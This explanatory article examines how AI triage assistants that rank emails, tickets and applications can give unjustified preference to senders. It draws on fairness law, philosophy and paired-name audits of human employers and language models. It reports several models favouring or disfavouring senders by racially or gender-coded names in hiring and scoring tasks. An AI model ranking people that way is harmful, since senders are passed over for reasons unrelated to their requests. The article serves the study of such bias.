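# Unjustified preferential treatment when AI assistants triage people's messages and requests

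## What does an AI assistant decide when it sorts messages and requests?

Triage is the sorting of incoming messages or requests by how soon, or whether, a person will deal with them. The word is associated with hospitals and armies, but secretaries, receptionists and caseworkers also triage letters and calls. Spam filters have long done a crude version for email, separating junk from everything else. Newer software also ranks the wanted messages, using large language models. Developers train these programs on huge amounts of text to continue a passage, then train them to follow instructions.

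The sender is the person whose message, support ticket, job application or request for help the assistant sorts. The user is the person or office the assistant sorts for. The operator is the organisation that configures the assistant and writes its standing instructions. At a help desk, the operator may be the company that runs the desk, while for a private inbox it is usually the firm that sells the assistant. A user who lets the assistant decide whose requests reach a human is delegating the choice of who gets attention, and the senders have no say in that delegation.

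### What can happen to a message

A triage assistant has six main decisions open to it, and it often makes several of them about the same message:

- rank it above or below other messages
- flag it as urgent, or as needing a reply
- route it to a particular person, team or queue
- summarise it, so that the user reads the assistant's words in place of the sender's
- draft a reply, which the user approves or the system sends by itself
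- archive it or mark it as read, so that it drops out of the user's view

Archiving is the only one of these that looks like a refusal, but a low rank can have the same effect because people run out of time. Suppose 40 messages arrive each day and the user has time for 10. The messages ranked 11th and 40th both get no attention that day. The user may reach the 11th the next day, since it will be first among those left over. Unless the assistant gives messages credit for time spent waiting, the user is unlikely ever to reach the 25th, because about two dozen new messages will outrank it on an ordinary day.

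The same example shows how much a small preference can matter. Suppose 20 of the 40 messages come from group A and 20 from group B, with urgency scores in both groups spread evenly from 0 to 100. An even-handed assistant puts about five messages from each group in the top ten. Adding 10 points to every message from group A raises the score needed for the top ten from about 75 to about 80. About 30% of A's messages and 20% of B's reach that score, so the user reads about six from A and four from B. If the user has time for only four messages, the same 10 points produce about three from A and one from B. If the user has time for all 40, the only effect on group B is a longer wait. The harm done by a fixed bonus therefore depends heavily on how little time the user has, and people tend to buy triage software when they are short of time.

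Summaries also affect how much attention each message gets, though less visibly. Anthropic's *Claude Duet*, the product page for a personal assistant, shows a sample morning brief for the owner of a café business. One company's changes to a $410,000 contract renewal get their own line. Another line covers all the customers behind 27 botched delivery orders, with refunds ready in draft. This is advertising copy, and the grouping is sensible enough. But if one of those customers had reported something worse than a wrong order, such as an allergic reaction, the owner would learn of it only if the assistant had singled it out.

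### How a language model produces an order

A language model has no built-in list of priorities, so a program has to prompt it to rank messages and requests. Programs commonly do this in one of three ways.

The simplest method is to score one message at a time. The program gives the model a single message with an instruction such as "rate the urgency from 1 to 10", repeats this for every message, and sorts by the scores, so 40 messages take 40 requests to the model. Ties are unavoidable because there are 40 messages and only ten possible scores, and the line between 10th and 11th place may well fall inside a tie. Whose message gets read then depends on something else, often just the time of arrival. An advantage of this method is that one sender's score does not depend on who else wrote that day.

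In pairwise ranking, the program gives the model two messages at a time, and the model chooses which should come first. The program can compare every message with every other and count wins, which takes 780 comparisons for 40 messages (40 × 39 ÷ 2). A standard sorting algorithm needs fewer than 200. Comparing two messages is often easier for a model than grading one in isolation. But the answers can be circular, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A, and the program then needs a rule for ordering them.

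In list ranking, the program puts all 40 messages into one prompt, the text it sends to the model, and the model writes out the whole order. This takes one request, so it is the cheapest method and a natural one for an assistant that writes a morning briefing. It is also the hardest to check. The model may skip a message or list it twice, and a message's place in the prompt can affect its rank, which researchers call position bias.

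Real products mix these methods with ordinary rules. A rule might move everything from the user's employer to the top, or remove newsletters, before a model reads any of the messages. Many systems also choose the words of their answers partly at random, so the same 40 messages can come back in a slightly different order on a second run.

Whichever method the program uses, the model usually receives more than the request. An email includes the sender's name and address, and the address may reveal an employer, a university or a country. The signature may add a job title. The writing shows how fluent the sender is, and sometimes which dialect they speak. Several of these details hint at the sender's ethnicity or social class, though no field in the email states either. A cue is a detail that signals a sender's group or standing.

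An assistant with access to the mailbox can also check whether the user has ever replied to a sender, and it may have access to much more than mail. *More personalized and proactive assistance in Gmail coming to business customers* (Barnes, 2026) describes a drafting tool that draws on past emails, chats and stored files. Anthropic advertises more than 6,000 connectors and plugins for Duet, including accounting, payroll and sales software, so in principle an assistant reading a customer's message could also see how much that customer has spent. Users can also limit what the assistant sees. *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* (Bell, 2026) explains how to give Meta's assistant specific messages without sharing the whole inbox.

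### What people use in late 2026

The most documented example is AI Inbox, a view inside Gmail, Google's email service. Google announced it on January 8, 2026, and at first opened it only to "trusted testers" (Munis, 2026, *Google takes first steps toward an AI product that can actually tackle*). It next went to US subscribers on Google's most expensive AI plan, and Android Authority reported a wider release at the company's 2026 developer conference. In October it began to reach Workspace accounts, which employers and schools buy, though still only for English-speaking users in the US (Mehta, 2026, *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails*). Most of Gmail's roughly 3 billion users do not have it yet.

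Google's help page *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox* describes two sections. "Suggested to-dos" lists high-priority items with the required action in bold, such as the due date of a bill. "Topics to catch up on" summarises updates that may be scattered over several threads. In the beta footage that Startup Daily described, the AI Inbox view contained no individual emails. According to the help page, AI Inbox draws only on the "Primary" tab, so it leaves out any message that Gmail has already filed under "Promotions", however urgent. The "Mark all as read" button also marks the underlying emails as read in the ordinary inbox, so a user can clear a message they have seen only as part of a summary.

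According to Google's launch post, *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, AI Inbox identifies the user's "VIPs" from signals such as whom the user emails frequently, who is in the contacts list, and relationships it infers from message content. This is probably a good guide for most people on most days, since a daughter's message does matter more to her father than a stranger's. But frequent contact reflects whom the user has given attention to in the past, so a first-time sender, such as a job-seeker without connections or a tenant writing to a new landlord, has to get through on content alone. That is possible, since Google's examples of high-stakes items are a bill due tomorrow and a dentist's reminder, and neither depends on a friendship. Google gives no weights for the signals, so an outsider cannot work out how urgent a stranger's message must be to rank above a routine one from a VIP.

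Google is also moving from sorting email towards acting on it. Gangwar and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Google could soon let Gemini handle your Gmail inbox for you*, found text in the Gmail app that points to a feature for handing AI Inbox tasks to Gemini, Google's model. Gemini would wait for confirmation before sending an email or marking a task as done. Gmail's head of product told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google’s guru of Gmail says there are 3 different types of AI*, that Google plans to move gradually from suggested replies to suggested actions, and eventually to an option that sends certain kinds of email automatically.

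Personal agents, a second group of products, sit outside the inbox and read it along with the user's other accounts. Three large ones appeared in autumn 2026. Meta launched Muse on September 8, OpenAI followed with Dots on September 29, and Anthropic announced Duet on October 21. Shao (2026), in *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet*, reported Meta's figure of more than 10 million people in the US and Canada who had set up a Muse agent by late October, about a quarter of whom use it on any given day. On December 2, OpenAI extended Dots to Plus subscribers worldwide (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Duet is smaller so far, as a research preview with a waitlist for paying US subscribers.

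All three makers present the choice of what to bring to the user as a selling point. OpenAI promises that Dots learn what matters to the user. Anthropic's page describes an assistant that briefs the user each morning and then "goes quiet until something needs you". Shao adds that Duet checks connected accounts every few hours, so much of its work is looking at new messages and not mentioning most of them. Not mentioning a message is also a triage decision, but the makers' safeguards mostly protect the user from an assistant that does too much. Meta's *Introducing Muse* lets users choose whether the agent may only read their mail or also send it, and promises that it will ask before sending an email or making a purchase. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) describes a read-only limit on what Dots do between conversations. These rules do little for a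 sender whose message the assistant reads and leaves out, because the assistant can do that without permission to send anything.

In *Blame My AI Agent* (November 25, 2026), the technology writer M.G. Siegler describes letting AI agents sort his email, and jokes that people who have not heard from him should blame the agent. He used to empty his inbox every day by "snoozing" messages, or hiding them until later, and spent more time managing email than answering it. Now Muse, Dots and Duet each send him a morning summary. He also built a page in Muse that lists the messages he needs to answer, any deadlines, and the status of things he is waiting for. He rejects every reply the agents draft because he wants to know what goes out in his name. At first he kept checking the inbox himself, but after a few months he is comfortable giving that up because he finds the agents very good at telling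 what matters.

This is one enthusiast's account, and comparing products was his job. Still, it is telling that he still checks the agents' drafts, which he could correct in a minute, but has stopped checking which messages they select, where a mistake leaves nothing on his screen. His good opinion of the sorting rests on the early weeks of double-checking and on whatever complaints have reached him since. A stranger whose message the agents passed over may never complain, or may complain by email, which the agents also sort.

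Organisations sort in much the same way, but they handle more messages and usually know less about the sender. Support software can label each ticket by subject, assign a priority, and route it to a queue, sometimes with a draft answer. Recruiting software can score applications against a job description, so a recruiter opens the highest-scoring ones first and may never reach the others. Public bodies have begun to use similar tools for welfare claims and emergency calls. In these settings the operator often writes the ranking rule, and the employee who works through the queue may have no say in it.

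### The paired test

Outsiders can't inspect these systems to see how much a name or a job title counted, so most of the evidence comes from paired tests, which researchers used on employers and landlords long before they used them on software. The experimenter writes two versions of a request that differ in only one cue. For example, the same complaint about a broken boiler might be signed by Emily Walsh in one version and Lakisha Washington in the other. Both versions go through the system under the same conditions, so a consistent difference in the results must come from the cue. A single pair proves little, since a model that picks words partly at random can treat even two identical messages differently. Researchers therefore run hundreds or thousands of pairs and count the discordant ones, in which the two versions receive different decisions. Suppose that 30 out of 200 pairs are discordant.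 If Emily comes out ahead in 15 and Lakisha in 15, the system is erratic but favours neither name. If Emily comes out ahead in 25, the system favours her, and her requests succeed more often by 10 percentage points (25 minus 5, out of 200). The test measures the size and direction of a preference, but whether the preference is justified depends on what the cue has to do with the request.

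## When is it unjustified to put one person ahead of another?

A triage assistant has to put some people ahead of others, so an unequal result doesn't by itself prove that a preference was unjustified. That depends on the assistant's reason for the preference, and the same reason can be good enough for one user but bad for another.

Suppose Amina Yusuf writes that the bakery where she worked for six years has closed and that she will lose her flat unless she pays $900 in back rent by Friday. She asks for work or any other help. She sends the same message to Tom, who used to share a house with her brother, to the hiring address of a catering company that needs a baker, and to the city's housing office, which makes emergency payments to people facing eviction. All three use an assistant to sort their messages, and none can answer everyone today.

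### Reasons for going first

Urgency is how soon something bad will happen if nobody answers, and need is how bad it will be. Amina's message shows both. A question about a form due tomorrow is urgent but not very serious, while someone with a chronic illness and no carer may be in great need but face no deadline. Either usually justifies priority because attention does more good there, but not when the user can do nothing about the problem. Urgency is also easy to fake. If an assistant rewards the word "urgent", senders will learn to type it, and the honest ones will fall behind. Need is a much weaker reason when the assistant has guessed it from the sender's name or country instead of finding it in the request.

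The catering company should read Amina's message before an accountant's because hers is more relevant to its work. But almost anything can become relevant to an organisation's goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* discusses a restaurant owner who would lose customers by hiring staff of a certain race, because the customers are racist. Race is then relevant to profit, but refusing to hire someone because of it still seems discriminatory. An assistant that learns whom a user wants to hear from could likewise come to treat a trait such as race as relevant because the user is prejudiced.

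An existing relationship, a promise or a paid service level gives one person a claim on the user that others don't have. A user owes friends more time than strangers, a help desk that promised a reply by noon should send one by noon, and a company may sell a four-hour response time. But people can only promise or sell what is theirs to give. A caseworker cannot promise her cousin a place at the front of the housing queue. An energy company can sell faster answers to billing questions, but if a customer on the cheapest tariff reports a smell of gas, what the customer pays should not affect who comes first.

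### One message, three users

The same facts about Amina carry different weight at the three addresses.

| Fact | Tom | Catering company | Housing office |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was a baker for six years | Hardly matters | Strong reason to read her early | Hardly matters |
| She loses her flat on Friday | A reason to help, alongside his friends' claims | Says nothing about whether she can do the job | Main reason to read her early |
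| The reader knows her brother | Good reason | Poor reason | Must not count |
| Her name suggests an ethnic group | No reason | Unlawful reason in the US | Must not count |

Tom may answer an old friend who wants help moving a sofa before he answers Amina. Some people would think less of him for it, but friendship partly consists of giving friends more of your time, and nobody has a right to an equal share of Tom's evening. His freedom has limits, because people can discriminate in private life too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent disinviting a child from a family gathering because the child is gay. Tom's freedom also covers only his own attachments. If two strangers send him identical messages and his assistant puts Claire Bennett above Lakisha Washington because of their names, Tom has no friendship with Claire that could justify the ranking, and he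 never chose the preference behind it.

The catering company has less freedom. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (in Title 42 of the U.S. Code) forbids employers to refuse to hire someone because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It also forbids them to "limit, segregate, or classify" applicants on those grounds in ways that tend to deprive them of opportunities. Sorting applications into those a recruiter reads and those nobody reads seems to fit this description well. The company may still prefer applicants who have experience or a food-safety certificate, or who can start on Monday. Preferring the owner's nephew is harder to justify because kinship is irrelevant to the job, though some philosophers consider nepotism a different fault from discrimination. Nepotism can also have discriminatory effects, since a firm whose staff all come from one ethnic group will probably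 stay that way if it hires their relatives.

The housing office owes every claimant equal consideration, because the money and the caseworkers' hours belong to the public. Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* describes a view on which publicly owned goods should be shared equally unless there is a moral reason to give one person more than another. On that view, unequal shares without such a reason justify a suspicion of favouritism. Caseworkers can consider everyone equally and still give some claims much more attention than others. Amina's eviction should go ahead of a change of address, because anyone else's eviction on Friday would too. If two claims are equally pressing and a caseworker has time for only one, Parfit's discussion suggests a lottery that gives both claimants the same chance. Order of arrival is a more common rule, but it favours people who can be at a computer when the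 office opens.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

In US law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their group, for example by ranking Amina lower because her name sounds Muslim. Under Title VII, a complainant need only show that race or another listed trait was a "motivating factor", even if the employer had other motives too.

Philosophers disagree about what "because of" means here. On one account, the decision-maker must have the person's trait in mind and treat it as a reason. On another, the trait only has to causally explain the result. The causal account is easier to apply to software because it doesn't require settling whether a language model has motives. The usual test is whether the result would have been different without the trait, which a paired test checks directly. But this can miss a real bias when something else would have produced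 the same result. Suppose the company's assistant marks Amina down for her name, and also sends every application without a CV to the bottom. If she forgot her CV, changing her name won't change the result. Testers therefore learn most from requests close to the cut-off, where a small difference can change the decision.

Disparate impact means that a rule looks neutral but produces worse results for one group without adequate justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who fires everyone under 5 feet 10 inches. The rule mentions only height, but it removes far more women than men. Height works as a proxy, a seemingly neutral detail that tracks group membership. An assistant might rank job applications by how polished the writing is, which would lower the ranking of many people who learned English as adults. That could be a fair criterion for a press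 officer, but it is hard to defend for a baker, whose job requires little writing.

In such cases, the statute first requires the complainant to show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The complainant can also win by identifying an acceptable alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt. If the elements of a decision process can't be separated, a court may treat the whole process as one practice, and it would probably have to treat a language model's ranking this way. Business necessity is not a defence to intentional discrimination, so the restaurant owner could not use the customers' prejudice as a defence.

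In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the federal guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional, although its opinion does not amend Title VII or end private claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Even if the legal claim disappeared, it would still be unfair to ignore a night baker's application because of its prose style.

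### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a standard that applies to one person at a time. A decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Formally, let D(g) be the decision that a person would receive if her group were g. The decision is counterfactually fair if, for every outcome y and every group a′ to which she could have belonged,

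$$\Pr[D(a) = y \mid x, a] = \Pr[D(a') = y \mid x, a]$$

Here a is the person's actual group, such as her ethnicity, and x covers the other facts on record. The decision can also depend on U, which stands for background factors that nobody observes and that the group does not cause. The left side is the chance of outcome y for the person as she is. The right side is the chance of the same outcome for the same person, with the same U, if her group had been a′. Calculating it takes three steps:

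1. Infer U from what is known about her.
2. Switch her group to a′ and work out what else would have changed as a result.
3. Make the decision again using the altered facts.

The second step makes this standard more demanding than a paired test. Suppose the housing office's assistant treats a long message as a sign of a serious case. Amina writes 60 words in her second language, but would have written 100 if she had grown up speaking English. A paired test that swaps her name for Claire's would not reveal the problem, because the message would still be 60 words long. The assistant still fails counterfactual fairness, because Amina would have ranked higher with the same housing problem and a different upbringing.

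Kusner and colleagues make a similar point about car insurance. In their example, aggressive drivers like red cars, and so do members of a certain race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars overcharges members of that race, even if it doesn't record race. If it does record race, a simple statistical model can subtract the effect of race on the choice of colour and infer how aggressive the driver is. The fair prediction therefore requires information that a cautious designer would remove. An employer who tried the same correction could violate Title VII, which forbids adjusting the results of employment-related tests by race.

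The main difficulty is that if Amina belonged to a different group, her trade, neighbourhood, savings and choice of words might also have been different. Kusner and colleagues' simplest recipe is to use only facts that group membership does not influence, which would leave a triage assistant with very little to go on. It could even stop the housing office from ranking by need. If discrimination in hiring left Amina's family poor, then with a different ethnicity she might have had $900 in the bank and no eviction to fear. The office's decision would differ between the two worlds and so fail the standard, even though the office's job is to help people who are about to lose their homes. Kusner and colleagues allow for path-specific versions, in which a decision may use some consequences of group membership. That is a sensible repair, but somebody still has to choose which consequences are acceptable,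 because the formula does not specify them.

Some critics see a more basic problem. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses a case from the 1970s in which Berkeley's graduate school admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. The gap vanished within departments, because more women had applied to the competitive ones. Causal models usually treat sex and choice of department as separate, so that an analyst can change either one alone. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many supposed effects of sex are part of what it means to be a woman in a given society. Without them, they argue, sex would be a bodily trait like shoe size, and it would be hard to explain why sex discrimination is worse than an irrational dislike of large feet. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*,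 conclude that choosing which facts to hold fixed involves a value judgement, which analysts should state openly.

A more modest standard changes only the message. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) compare two prompts that differ only in the words indicating a group. They require the model's conclusions, recommendations and tone to be about equally likely under both. A paired test measures this without imagining a different life for Amina. The standard still needs exceptions, since a patient's sex can affect how urgent abdominal pain is. Demir and colleagues therefore labelled each of their roughly 2,500 pairs of prompts by whether the group should affect the answer.

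*AgentFairBench* (2026) warns that names which signal race also signal social class and familiarity, and that no test based on names can fully separate the three. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work by Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts and found that the size and even the direction of a measured bias depended on which cue they used to signal a group. If swapping a name changes the ranking, a tester can therefore be more confident that the name caused the change than that race did. This uncertainty matters less for the housing office than it might seem, because race, class and the familiarity of a name are all bad reasons to make a claimant wait.

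### Tilting towards the disadvantaged

Suppose that Amina and Claire send the housing office identical messages, and the assistant puts Amina first because her name suggests that she comes from a poorer community. Researchers disagree about preferences of this kind. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) made models choose between researchers from richer and poorer countries. They say that favouring the poorer country can be read as "a defensible tie-breaking rule". But in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) say that a screener that systematically favours either group of job applicants fails to treat applicants equally.

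The best-known philosophical support for favoring worse-off people is what Parfit calls the Priority View, that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. He compares the worse off to people at high altitude, who would struggle just as much to breathe if nobody lived lower down. Huemer (2012), in *Against Equality and Priority*, argues that a benefit to a badly off person adds no more to the world's value than an equal benefit to someone better off. He derives this from three premises: one world is better than another if it is better for everyone; it is also better if it has more total and average well-being and no greater inequality; and "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C).

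The two views often agree in practice. An emergency payment of $900 does far more for Amina than for someone with savings, so Huemer can put her first as well. They disagree when the better-off person would gain as much as the worse-off person, or slightly more.

Neither view is about groups, though. Parfit gives priority to badly off individuals, and a name or country is only a clue to who they are. Suppose that 60% of claimants from Amina's community and 40% from Claire's are in serious need, and the office picks one from each at random. In 36% of such pairs only the claimant from Amina's community is in serious need (0.6 × 0.6), and in 16% only the one from Claire's is (0.4 × 0.4). Always favouring Amina's community therefore helps the needier person in 36% of pairs and passes them over in 16%, while a coin toss would do each in 26%. The preference does better on average, but it passes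 over some people in serious need because of their names. Asking both claimants when they have to leave their homes would do better still and take very little effort.

Parfit also distinguishes people with urgent needs from people whose lives are worse overall. He imagines a choice between treating a painful illness that occasionally strikes the rich and paying for seaside holidays for the poor. An assistant can usually judge urgent need from the request, but to rank people by how their whole lives have gone, it would have to guess at facts most messages do not contain.

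Supporters of the argument from past exclusion hold that a group institutions have long ignored has a claim to be heard now, even when a particular member is doing well. Some philosophers reserve the word "discrimination" for harm to disadvantaged groups, so ranking Claire below Amina would not count. Others apply the word to treatment based on any trait that shapes how people are treated across much of social life, a definition that covers Claire as well. Title VII mostly takes the second approach. It protects "any individual" and does not require employers to give preference to correct an imbalance between groups. But it lets businesses on or near an Indian reservation prefer Native Americans who live there, if the employer has publicly announced the practice.

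The requirement to announce a preference publicly is a useful model for triage. As far as the law allows, a housing office could openly adopt a preference for some claimants, give its reasons and let people challenge it. When a preference comes from a model's training instead, the office did not choose it, claimants do not know about it, and it may change size or direction when the supplier updates the model. Even someone who firmly believes in priority for the disadvantaged has good reason to object to a preference introduced this way.

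### When rank is evidence and when it is prestige

Rank is harder to judge than race because it is often relevant. If Amina signs as "head baker", a catering company learns that she has probably run a kitchen, but signing as "Dr Yusuf" tells the housing office nothing relevant to her eviction. Favoring important people is often lawful even when it is unfair, because Title VII's list of traits doesn't include rank or wealth, and the U.S. Code expressly allows genuine seniority and merit systems as long as any differences do not result from an intention to discriminate.

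The reasons that models gave in AlDahoul and colleagues' experiment mixed the two kinds of preference. When a model chose a tenured professor over junior researchers, it tended to mention accountability and ethical oversight, but also the respect that a professor commands. Respect doesn't give the professor a better claim to confidential patient data or to a copy of a published article. Accountability is a fair consideration for the patient data, since someone must answer for any misuse, but it matters much less for the article.

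One way to separate evidence from prestige is to state in the message whatever the sender's title is supposed to show. Suppose an undergraduate asks for the patient data, names a supervisor who takes responsibility for it, and attaches the ethics board's approval. If the assistant still puts a professor with the same paperwork first, the remaining preference is mostly due to prestige. The test is imperfect because a long career may be evidence of good judgement that no attachment can document. It also doesn't account for how people gained their rank. Where a profession kept women out until recently, most of its senior members are men, so even a well-founded preference for experience will carry some of the effects of that exclusion into how the assistant ranks requests.

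## Does the sender's name change the result?

Experiments on employers and elected officials provide a yardstick for language models, and many of the names that researchers now test them with.

### How employers and officials respond to names

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés, under names such as Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington, to employers who had advertised jobs in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They used birth certificates to find distinctively White or Black first names, then asked people in public places in Chicago whether the names sounded White or Black to them. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker résumés, and the researchers randomly gave one of each pair a Black-sounding name.

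Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. Eight more years of experience would raise the callback rate by about as much as this gap of 3.2 percentage points. A stronger résumé raised the rate for White names from 8.5% to 10.8%, but for Black names only from 6.2% to 6.7%. The gap was about the same among employers who described themselves as "Equal Opportunity Employers" as among other employers.

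In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran a much larger version, sending more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs to 108 of the biggest US companies. The companies contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days, and a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

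An official's inbox is a closer parallel to triage, because constituents don't have to compete with others to deserve a reply. For *Do Politicians Racially Discriminate Against Constituents?*, Butler and Broockman (2011) emailed US state legislators to ask for help registering to vote. They sent 4,859 emails, signed either Jake Mueller or DeShawn Jackson, according to a journal note reprinted in *Racism is dead?*. DeShawn received significantly fewer replies. Some emails mentioned a party preference, to test whether legislators ignored DeShawn because they assumed he supported the other party. That assumption didn't fully explain the gap, since White legislators reportedly answered DeShawn less often even when they had reason to think he shared their party. The bias was about as strong among Democrats as among Republicans. Minority legislators replied to DeShawn more often than to Jake.

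For *State legislators are less likely to respond to constituents*, Gell-Redman, Visalvanich and colleagues wrote to more than 5,000 elected officials in 42 states. Black and Hispanic senders received fewer replies than White senders, especially from Republicans, and Asian senders received fewer still from both parties. A later experiment found no average gap in replies between Black and White constituents, but legislators answered Latino constituents less often than either group.

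Names also signal social class, so these gaps might partly reflect class bias. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared the callback rate for each first name with the typical education of mothers who chose it, and found little relationship. *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names* used public records to estimate what each name might signal about a sender's income and political resources, and found no evidence that legislators responded to those signals. Race therefore seems to explain the gaps better than class does when people make the decisions. We can't assume the same of language models, which learned about names from text.

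### The first tests of language models

By 2024 several research groups were running similar experiments on language models, and they disagreed about which names the models preferred.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. A program can then rank résumés by how close their numbers are to those of a job description. Help-desk software can match tickets to teams in the same way. Wilson and Caliskan added names to 554 résumés and compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They kept the closest 10% of résumés for each job and tested whether any group appeared there too often.

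White names came out significantly ahead in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Male names were ahead in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%. These percentages count tests and don't measure the size of the preference. A model that favoured White names by a small, consistent margin in every occupation would put them ahead in 100% of the tests.

The result also depended heavily on the choice of names. Wilson and Caliskan had picked White names that were about 5.5 times as common in ordinary text as the Black names, to match the sizes of the two populations. When they switched to White names that were about as rare as the Black names, the preference reversed, with Black names favored in 51.9% of the tests and White names in 22.2%. Much of the original preference may therefore have been for common names. A rare name is still a poor reason to pass over an applicant, but this fault differs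 from a preference for White people because it could also hurt a White applicant with an unusual name.

*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. Women scored 0.45 points higher than men with similar qualifications, and Black applicants scored 0.07 points lower than White ones.

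*Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (An, Acquaye and colleagues, 2024) tested five models by having them write emails telling applicants the outcome of their applications. The prompts gave a first name, and sometimes a job and a level of qualification, but not the outcome, so the model had to make one up. Over more than 2 million emails, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest acceptance rates ranged from 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Hispanic men had the lowest acceptance rate in three of the five models. Employers are unlikely to hire this way, but triage assistants do draft replies, and a busy user could easily ask for one without saying what the answer should be.

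The name mattered most in borderline cases. The model Mistral-7b accepted about 98% of White men and White women when the prompt called them "highly qualified", and under 1% when it called them "not qualified". When they were "somewhat qualified", it accepted 53% of the men and 43% of the women. This 10-point gap becomes much smaller when the results are averaged over all the emails.

In *What's in a Name?*, Haim, Salinas and Nyarko (2024) asked language models for numbers instead of decisions. Their 42 prompts asked, for example, how much to offer for a used car, what salary to propose and how likely a chess player was to win. They ran each prompt 100 times with each of 40 names, mainly on GPT-4. Black women's names generally got the least favorable answers. When the prompt gave no details about the car, for example, the model suggested a much lower opening offer if the seller had a Black-sounding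 name. Adding non-numerical details sometimes narrowed the gaps and sometimes widened them, but adding a directly relevant number, such as the car's estimated value, mostly eliminated them.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, found a preference in the opposite direction. They took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including transcripts of recorded interviews, and made eight versions of each by changing names, pronouns and similar details. The versions covered four racial or ethnic groups and two genders. Eight models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones. To test whether GPT-3.5 was responding to the district's diverse pupils, the researchers replaced the district with a mostly White one in West Virginia,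 but the preference remained. In the version published as *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), they suggest that developers' attempts to remove bias may have caused the preference.

Differences between models can't fully explain these disagreements, because GPT-3.5 appears in four of the experiments and did something different in most of them. It gave Black men lower scores on short invented résumés, but rated Black candidates higher when reading real teaching applications. It suggested lower offers to Black sellers. When it wrote the outcome emails, it accepted Hispanic women most often and Hispanic men least often. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, which may explain some of this variation, but the task and the wording of the prompt clearly matter a great deal.

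### Fourteen models on the same test

Gao and colleagues removed much of that confusion by giving 14 models the same task. They took 6,006 advertisements for entry-level jobs in the US and made four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. Each model played a hiring manager, saw one candidate at a time, and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. The researchers turned off random word choice so that the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

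The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, produced a yes for only the White-named candidate in 953 of 24,024 pairs and for only the Black-named candidate in 443. The other pairs were ties, so the yes rate was 2.12 percentage points higher for White-named candidates.

To check whether chance could explain such a split, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores the ties:

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

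Here b is the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate got a yes, and c is the number in which only the Black-named candidate did. If the name made no difference, b and c would be about equal, and the result would exceed 3.84 only one time in 20. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the result is about 186.

Gao and colleagues describe this gap as larger than the human one, which they put at 1.6 points. Kline and colleagues' own headline figure is 2.1 points, so GPT-3.5-turbo was about as biased as the large employers. It was also very lenient, approving 91% of candidates. It rejected about 8% of the White-named candidates and 10% of the Black-named ones.

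None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. The table gives the gaps in percentage points. Positive numbers mean a preference for White names or men, negative numbers mean a preference for Black names or women, and brackets mark gaps too small to distinguish from zero.

| Model | Said yes (race test) | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
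| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | (−0.14) | (+0.11) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | (−0.16) | −0.68 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | (−0.16) | −0.53 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | (−0.35) | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | (−0.03) |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | no result |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
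| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |

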